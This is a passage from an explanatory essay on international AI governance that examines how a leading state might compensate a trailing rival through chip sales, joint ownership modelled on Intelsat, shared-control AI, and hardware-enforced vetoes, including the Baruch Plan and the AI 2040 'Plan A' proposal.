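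The pact can survive some secrecy. A laggard might do research in secret, but an accident could expose it, and the chance of winning may be too small to make the research worthwhile. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one piece of knowledge every fixed number of rounds. This version is more fragile, because a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share and will then appear to be cheating.

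The argument has two larger weaknesses. First, the model assumes that the laggard can restart research at full speed, but a country that had closed its laboratories would need time to rebuild them. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might permit research in related areas, which would also help the laggard keep its scientists. Second, the pact protects the laggard only until the breakthrough, which takes 25 rounds on average in the example. After that, although the leader has compensated the laggard for holding back, it keeps its final discovery and the laggard suffers the full loss from defeat.

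### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a treaty that would make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. They had reason to make concessions because some of the objectors could have built a bomb within about a decade.

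About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Civilian technology probably helped to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable, though American security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. One historian denies that the treaty was a technology-sharing bargain, since the United States also helped some countries that had not joined. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

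An AI pact would have more trouble than a nuclear pact in separating safe help from dangerous help. Inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, but the same AI chip can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day.

### What Washington offered China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to satisfy US limits on exports to China. It was much slower at calculation than Nvidia's best chips but good at running models. In April 2025 the US government halted sales by requiring a licence. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales.

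A larger offer followed on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. This time the government wanted a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The terms appeared in January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming that they should refuse it, provided that the seller met certain conditions:

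- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- A laboratory in the United States must test chips from every shipment before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the seller must list remote users based in China and several other countries.

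The second condition limited China's gains relative to America's by letting it add H200s only if American customers had bought at least twice as many. The last condition meant that access would be monitored even though the chips would be in China. Washington could collect its fee through a separate 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, described in Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), because chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing.

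### Why Beijing held back

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in. The regulator cited a proposal by American legislators to require exported chips to report their location, and claims that the technology for disabling chips remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, but a buyer would find it very hard to prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden switch. Officials later discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

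Dependence was a more obvious worry, since US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that July that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing was also trying to build up its own chip makers, which would lose customers if Nvidia's chips became freely available. Sending the H200 through an American laboratory is unlikely to have reassured anyone who feared tampering.

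In December 2025, soon after Trump announced the H200 sales, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing partly relented in July 2026. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy limited numbers if they explained why they needed them, and that the total might be under 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

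Few chips had arrived by then. On 14 July a senior US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* added that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

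### Where the chip trade stands

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter but was no longer shipping them by 17 November. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

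Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi spoke in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. At the end of the month, a White House adviser threatened tighter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Global Times). Chinese analysts in the same article thought that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.

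Some restricted chips have certainly reached China. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate that smuggling continues (Euronews, *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?*, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, at least five times the number that Beijing was considering letting in legally.

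### A sale without a promise in return

China did not have to slow its AI programme or accept safety rules to buy the H20 or H200 chips, so these sales were not compensation. Washington wanted a share of the revenue, and Nvidia wanted to sell in China. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, the export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese programmers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Chinese chip makers would find it harder to replace Nvidia's products with their own.

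Beijing's reluctance is some evidence that it would accept worse or fewer chips in exchange for independence. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and protecting domestic manufacturers is an ordinary commercial aim. Beijing's change of course in July suggests that it will accept dependence when it needs compute badly enough, if it can limit the quantity of chips.

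An offer of chips in return for restraint would need terms that these sales lacked. The recipient would want a fixed quantity over several years, a long notice period before any cut-off, and the right to have its own engineers examine the chips. It would also want spare parts and software that worked without the seller's help. Each term would make the chips more valuable to the recipient and harder for the leader to use as leverage if the recipient broke its promise.

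## Offers of votes: joint ownership of an AI project

A trailing side that wants more than access could ask to own part of the project that develops the AI and to vote on its decisions. The United States shared an important technology in this way in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends Intelsat as a model for governments that want to develop AGI together.

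### How Intelsat divided the votes

Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits, and their companies won contracts in proportion to the members' investment if their price and quality were competitive. Votes depended on use, which was first estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 km also counted, so calls between Hawaii and the mainland raised the American share.

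The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

Besides its majority, the United States needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least one European country. The European members had about 31% and could block a decision if they stayed together. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days on a budget, a contract, a launch or the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with just Canada, Japan and Australia. Members made most decisions unanimously, so they rarely had to count votes this carefully.

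### What the United States gave up and what it gained

The 1964 terms were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position at first in return for a promise of new negotiations. The United States wanted control over the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and was willing to have less influence later.

Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, so the country could no longer win a weighted vote alone. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Management passed to Intelsat from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose. Members gained a procedure for starting regional satellite systems, which the temporary terms had ruled out.

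The United States could have built the satellites without partners. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the US government wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed on them would have impressed them less. The United States also needed foreign governments to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations.

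MacAskill and Hadshar say the plan largely worked. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union started a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing votes with allies, but not for compensating a rival that gives up a race. The Europeans had considered building their own system and concluded that they lacked the technology, so the United States did not have to persuade them to give up a race they might have won. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union, its actual rival, would delay them. Armed forces also ran their own satellites separately from Intelsat, whereas an AGI project would itself produce systems with obvious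 military uses.

### A version of Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafts a treaty based on the precedent. He tentatively favours such a project, and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important for producing advanced chips.

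Ownership would also determine votes:

| Owners | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and would pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. Members could not use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the project's permission. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The aim is a temporary monopoly, which would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it.

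Countries that stayed out would be in good standing if they respected the same training limit and did not attack members. Besides equity, they would get cheap but restricted access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Brazil would own roughly 0.16% of the project and would receive about $8 billion if the project distributed $5 trillion in profits. This share would not give Brazil a seat on the board, because seats are only for countries that have made more than 1% of the investment.

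The United States has reasons to accept partners. They would share the cost, supply researchers and fill American chip orders first. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to start a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill thinks such threats would become more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion soon.

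### Which decisions could the other members block?

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and nobody could stop it. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
- limiting the goals and loyalties that the AI may have
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- deciding whether a country is in good standing
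- changing the treaty

Starting a new training run is not on this list. The United States could presumably order one by itself, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. A trailing state that fears the leader's next system would therefore have little say over when the project built it.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders hold 15%, so the nine founders together could pass one with 67%. All the other owners would have 33%, just short of the third needed to block a decision, but they could block one if a founder of average size joined them.

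But companies and individuals would not get votes for their shares. If they bought 22% of the project, and only voting shares counted, the American 52% would be two-thirds of the remaining 78%. The United States could also reach two-thirds at the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. Until it sold any, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5%. It could then make even major decisions alone, including changes to the treaty.

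MacAskill's main proposal avoids this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to consent. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision, however few shares they owned. This rule is the allies' best protection, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

China would have less influence. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he would encourage China to join and excludes Taiwan from the founders partly to make that easier. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it would need almost ten more percentage points to block a major decision. Its consent would not count towards the six founders either.

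The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. America's allies in Intelsat could wait for better terms because the American lead was shrinking. But the American lead in AI might be much larger five years after AGI, so allies would be wise to negotiate the permanent terms before helping to build the system.

### A partnership in which allies give advice

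Belfield expects the United States to offer its allies even less. Under his proposed public-private partnership, the allies would help pay for the most advanced training runs, but Washington would probably only notify and consult them before making its own decisions. Belfield considered requiring unanimity, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, but any of these could cause gridlock or let the allies outvote the United States.

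He compares the AI partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners belong to one of three tiers. The tiers reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they receive the aircraft. Allies could similarly negotiate their access before joining. If they later disliked an American decision, they could object or withdraw.

The partners' threat to withdraw is serious while the United States needs their money, engineers and chips. It weakens once the project has the chips it needs, especially since Belfield would put the data centres in the United States. Brockman and Sutskever worried that their own threat to leave OpenAI would weaken too.

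Consultation could still make a surprise attack less likely. A president who wanted to use AI against another country would find it harder to keep the plan secret from several governments and companies. The partners would need to tell one another about the timing, size and risks of each training run, and could pass some of that information to China. Belfield would also let rivals monitor the project the way the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces.

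### Votes for allies and benefits for rivals

These projects offer votes mostly to countries that are already friendly with the leader:

| Project | United States | Allies | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat in 1964 | 60.1% of the votes | The other votes, which could block important decisions | The Soviet Union stayed out and built its own system |
| Intelsat for AGI | 52% of the votes | 15% for the other founders, and perhaps the power to block major decisions | China could buy shares, or receive equity and restricted access for respecting the training limit |
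| Allied partnership | The final decision | Access and consultation | Monitoring and reassurance |

China is the country most able to continue the race, so this division gives the strongest protection to the states that need the least persuading. It may still be the only division that Washington would agree to. An allied project could also widen the American lead and reduce the pressure to hurry, but China might see the project as a larger and richer opponent.

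Cankaya and Krys argue for wider sharing in *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's case for racing. They consider it false and extremely dangerous to believe that a country with superintelligence would inevitably turn it into a weapon and become untouchable. In their view, the largest problems that AI creates call for cooperation between rival countries and companies. Sharing the benefits of the best systems, and even some power over them, could help rivals build a partnership that benefits them all.

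Their argument is most persuasive if AI gives its owner a useful but limited advantage, because the leader then risks little by granting its rival some votes. If AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival would need votes far more, but the leader would also be more reluctant to grant them.

Spying is the most practical reason to exclude a rival. Belfield thinks admitting one would create an unacceptably high risk of theft, because the project would hold the world's most valuable models and training methods. Keeping rivals out would not remove the risk. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen, and other spies on the project were American.

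The rival might also want to use its votes for purposes the other members oppose. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States and China compete over technology because they want different world orders, and that AI is a source of power to shape the world order. If so, the two governments would bring their disagreement to the joint project's board. They might agree to stop an AI that could kill everyone but deadlock over what the project's AI should tell people about democracy.

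MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he expects its members to demand checks on one another. He also thinks a project led by the United Nations would risk stalemate and require more concessions to authoritarian governments. But he acknowledges that a coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

Votes and technical access can be separated. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a small group could have full access to the technology while other members had less. For example, China could vote on deploying a dangerous model and send experts to observe the model's safety tests on the project's premises, without receiving the weights. This would reduce the risk of theft. The experts would still learn something from the tests, though, and China would have to trust that it was seeing the right model.

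International supervision is another possibility. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had suggested a US-led global system of AI governance that China might join. Lehane compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. The Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal from 1946, would have gone further by putting atomic energy under international control.

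### One AI with several owners

All these plans leave the decisions to people on a board, but the owners could also build their shares of control into the AI itself. Critch and Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that this could help prevent races. If only one party can control a powerful system, everyone wants to build it first. An AI that could take account of the beliefs and values of several parties would give them less reason to hurry. Competition law could again be an obstacle for companies.

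In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how an AI should act for two parties who want different things. They looked for plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party judges the plans by its own beliefs.

If the parties have the same beliefs, the AI gives each party's interests a fixed weight, such as 60% and 40%, and chooses the actions with the highest weighted total. The economist John Harsanyi had already proved a version of this result.

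A fixed weight is no longer enough when the parties disagree about what will happen. Suppose Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, although one of them will get nothing.

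The robot is in effect settling a bet. Critch and Russell proved that every Pareto-optimal plan follows the same pattern. The AI has to judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and the weight it gives each party changes as events unfold:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the party gave to what happened

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the AI scales the weights to add up to 100%. A party gains influence when its beliefs predict the AI's observations better than the other party's do.

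### Two states and three years of progress

Suppose two states jointly own an AI that divides resources between them, and the two start with equal weights. State A puts the chance of a major AI breakthrough in any year at 80%, while State B puts it at 40%. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, as in Drexler's argument about AI wealth, each state should get a share of resources equal to its weight.

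If there is a breakthrough in the first year, the weights change in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so State A gets two-thirds of the total weight and State B gets one-third. The table shows the weights after three years.

| Years with a breakthrough | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0 | 4% | 96% |

Before the first year, both states have reason to be pleased with this plan, because each expects, given its own beliefs, to end up with 69% of the resources on average. They cannot both be right, since the two shares add up to more than 100%.

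After three breakthroughs, State B has 11% of the votes instead of the half it would have kept under fixed weights. It made a reasonable bet given what it believed, but it would now be better off if it had never agreed. It has also lost most of its influence just as AI has become much more powerful, which is the kind of defeat joint ownership was supposed to prevent.

State B would then be tempted to break the agreement, for instance by restarting its own AI programme. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result helps negotiators only if the parties remain willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled. If State B is too weak to break the agreement, its regret may not threaten the deal, but a state that foresees ending up in this position may refuse to sign.

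The states could limit the damage by agreeing that neither weight could fall below 25%. By their own estimates, each would then expect about 63% of the resources instead of 69%, but would keep a quarter of them even in the worst case. A state that cares more about avoiding subjugation than about maximising its share would probably accept this modest reduction.

### What the theorem leaves to negotiators

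The theorem does not determine the parties' starting weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an AI that serves only one party can also be Pareto-optimal, because any change would make that party worse off. The two states would therefore still have to bargain over their starting weights, and each would compare the result with its outside option. Each could ask for more by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

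The parties might also lie about their beliefs to influence how the AI serves them. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes, has taken this into account and still disagrees, but real governments keep secrets. If State A expects a breakthrough because its laboratory has already made one, State B would be foolish to accept the bet. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for such information, but leaves the method for future work.

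Even if all parties were honest, engineers would have to make the AI follow the agreed weights. Critch and Russell note that aligning an AI with one person's values is already very difficult. The owners would also have to stop anyone from retraining the AI or feeding it false observations. If the data centres were all in State A, State B's weight would be safe only while State A left the software alone.

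## Offers of a veto: the power to stop a rival's AI

A trailing state that expects to be outvoted on the board of a joint AI project might prefer a veto. The veto would let it block any training run it feared, though it still couldn't pass anything alone.

How much protection a veto gives depends on what happens when the members disagree. If AI chips keep running unless every member agrees to stop them, the veto protects whoever wants to carry on, which is usually the leader. If the chips stop unless every member agrees to let them run, the trailing state can halt the leader's programme by withholding its approval.

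### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. Under his proposal, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), countries could still run research reactors and produce some atomic power under licence. Only the authority could study atomic explosives or operate dangerous plants, and anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

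The United States would give up its position in stages. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once a system of control and punishment was working. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish that right for atomic violations: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He feared that a country could seize one of the authority's plants and have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a long debate.

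### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that month with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). This would have required the United States to give up its bombs when the Soviet Union did not yet have any.

In July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which gives the Soviet case, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States had the majority. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and accept punishments it could not block, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. If the plan had collapsed halfway, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb,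 but the Soviet programme would have lost time.

Baruch was just as firm. The Ashburton Guardian's *United States' Stand* (1946) reported him saying in October that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto, and that disarming alone would be suicide. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, adds that the country was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

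Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan. Some blame the terms, which Baruch had made harsher than those of an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Others think Stalin wanted his own bomb and the talks could not have changed his mind. His crash programme to build one continued throughout the talks.

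Soviet documents lend some support to the second view. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. However, most of the papers from Stalin's files date from the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko had already refused by then, so these papers are weaker evidence of how Moscow would have answered a better offer in June.

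Baruch argued that a veto over punishment lets a violator block its own punishment, and Gromyko argued that without any veto a minority has to trust the majority. Both arguments are good, and an AI agreement could avoid part of the conflict between them by giving the trailing side a veto over dangerous new work but not over penalties for breaking the rules.

### A veto inside the chip

One way to enforce a veto is to build it into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor would apply rules that only an agreed group of governments could change. The chip would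 stop working unless the second processor received a newly signed update at regular intervals, such as every three months.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two forms of mutual veto. In the simpler form, each bloc of states can disable much of the other blocs' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. In the narrower form, a bloc can block only new kinds of frontier training run or much larger deployments of existing models, so hospitals and banks could keep using their AI during a dispute. The narrower veto is harder to build because the chips have to detect what kind of work they are running.

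Aarne and Petrie want the veto to give lagging states enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they do not expect states to use it often. They compare it with a form of deterrence described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Withholding a licence could stop such a project without a cyberattack or a missile strike.

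Each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a switch in the device, as Beijing suspected had been done with Nvidia's H20. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each enclosure, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

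Even if the device worked perfectly, a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. The other states would have some time to react.

### How many signatures should keep the chips running?

Suppose the United States, China and a group of smaller states each hold one key, and all three must sign any change to the rules. They also need a way to extend the existing rules when they can't agree on new ones, because otherwise every chip would stop when the last update expired. The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who has a veto over the chips themselves.

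| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Who can stop the chips? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | A state agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the old ones for some of its own chips |
| Two | Any two together | Two blocs can extort concessions from the third |
| Three | Any one alone | One bloc can hold everyone's chips hostage |

Only the arrangement in the last row gives a trailing state a full veto. In the other two, the trailing state can block new rules but can't halt the leader's AI by itself. Aarne and Petrie's basic design lets some fraction of the key holders, such as a majority, extend the rules. They acknowledge an argument for a full veto, that AI development could endanger everyone and so should require every major stakeholder's consent. A full veto would be easier to accept if it stopped only research chips, while chips that served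 existing users fell back on a basic list of permitted uses.

A full veto is most dangerous if one state finds a way round the device. That state could unlock its own chips, then shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make built-in rules unacceptable to many important states. They expect an agreement based only on monitoring to be more stable in this respect, because a state that caught another cheating could resume racing at once, without having to unlock its chips first.

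Whether anyone would cheat depends on what winning is worth. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two blocs would probably keep an agreement if racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power. This is roughly the break-even point. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If winning were worth twice as much as today's balance, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to make keeping the agreement as good as cheating.

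### What engineers can build now

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. Four of them matter most for a veto.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centres | Usable now |
| Software that checks roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Off-switches and licences inside the chip | Need research and development |
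| Signatures from several governments before a training run can start | Speculative, with no prototype |

The narrow veto, which would do the least harm to ordinary users, is therefore the furthest from ready. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if a government failed to answer. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chip, and another four years to get them into enough machines. If the work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

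A cruder method needs no new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if a country keeps its chips in monitored data centres, each centre's operator can cut the power from a single point. Foreign inspectors could confirm that the machines were off, but they would need the host government's cooperation to turn them off. The trailing side would therefore have evidence of a violation but no way to stop it.

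Undeclared chips would escape either kind of veto. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but when it searched for large data centres, it found the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

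### Plan A's bargain between Washington and Beijing

Plan A, the agreement in the scenario *AI 2040*, would deal with an uncooperative host by moving the data centres within the rival's reach. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not predict it. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The United States and China begin by declaring their AI chips, and the whole world pauses new training runs, as hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*. Inspectors from both countries watch the few factories that make AI chips, and these factories may sell only to licensed customers. Nearly all existing chips move to data centres that both countries audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment for monitoring them would take one or two years to prepare.

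After long negotiations, training resumes under a ceiling on AI capability. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, until they pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people. Companies must publish their algorithms. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the purpose as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The public and both governments would see new methods early enough to argue about banning them.

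The last term is "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear standoff. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a possible version in which the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would put its data centres in Canada. The US chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. If either side caught the other breaking the agreement, it could wreck the other's AI industry. Engineers have yet to develop the off-switches that the messages depend on, but the data centres could be put in these exposed locations without them.

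The power to destroy compute is central to the plan because the world would keep building data centres while holding AI below the ceiling. If the deal collapsed, companies could suddenly use all that compute for AI research. Forethought calls this stockpile "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a fast intelligence explosion even if none would have happened without the deal.

In the scenario China is the trailing side, and it gains something different from each term.

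| Term | What China gains | What China must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control of new chips | The United States can't secretly widen its lead in compute | Foreign inspectors in its own factories |
| Audited data centres | Early warning if the United States starts to race | The United States can watch China's research too |
| Open research | American algorithms, without years of catching up | It must publish its own, and other countries and groups can learn from both |
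| A shared ceiling | The United States can't turn a lead into a decisive strategic advantage | China can't overtake it either |
| Power to destroy compute | A way to stop the United States that does not depend on the outcome of a war | The United States can do the same to China |

Together these terms offer China much more than a seat on an American board. The ceiling protects it during the agreement, and the threat of destruction is meant to protect it if the agreement fails. But this protection depends on how well the search finds hidden chips. The plan's designers estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, which a government could divide among 30 sites, each near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. The designers calculate that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach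 a decisive advantage, which is one reason they want the plan to finish by about 2040.

China might also think it doesn't need such an intrusive deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and China ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, conceded that the argument that China would consent would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

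### Yelling at each other, then destruction

The main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how each country could watch the other and destroy its compute but gives no procedure for deciding which AI projects to allow. The critique's example comes from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. This could be extremely profitable, but safety checks before release would no longer be enough. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

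The critique argues that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results from raw power. A government asked to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of its data centres. Without an answer, the critique suggests, the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". According to the critique, probably no procedure would suit both governments, much as Friedman doubts that any terms would.

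Kokotajlo replied that the designers had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had chosen well, because open research and the threat of destruction alone would improve on an open race. That may be true, but it does not show that two suspicious governments would sign.

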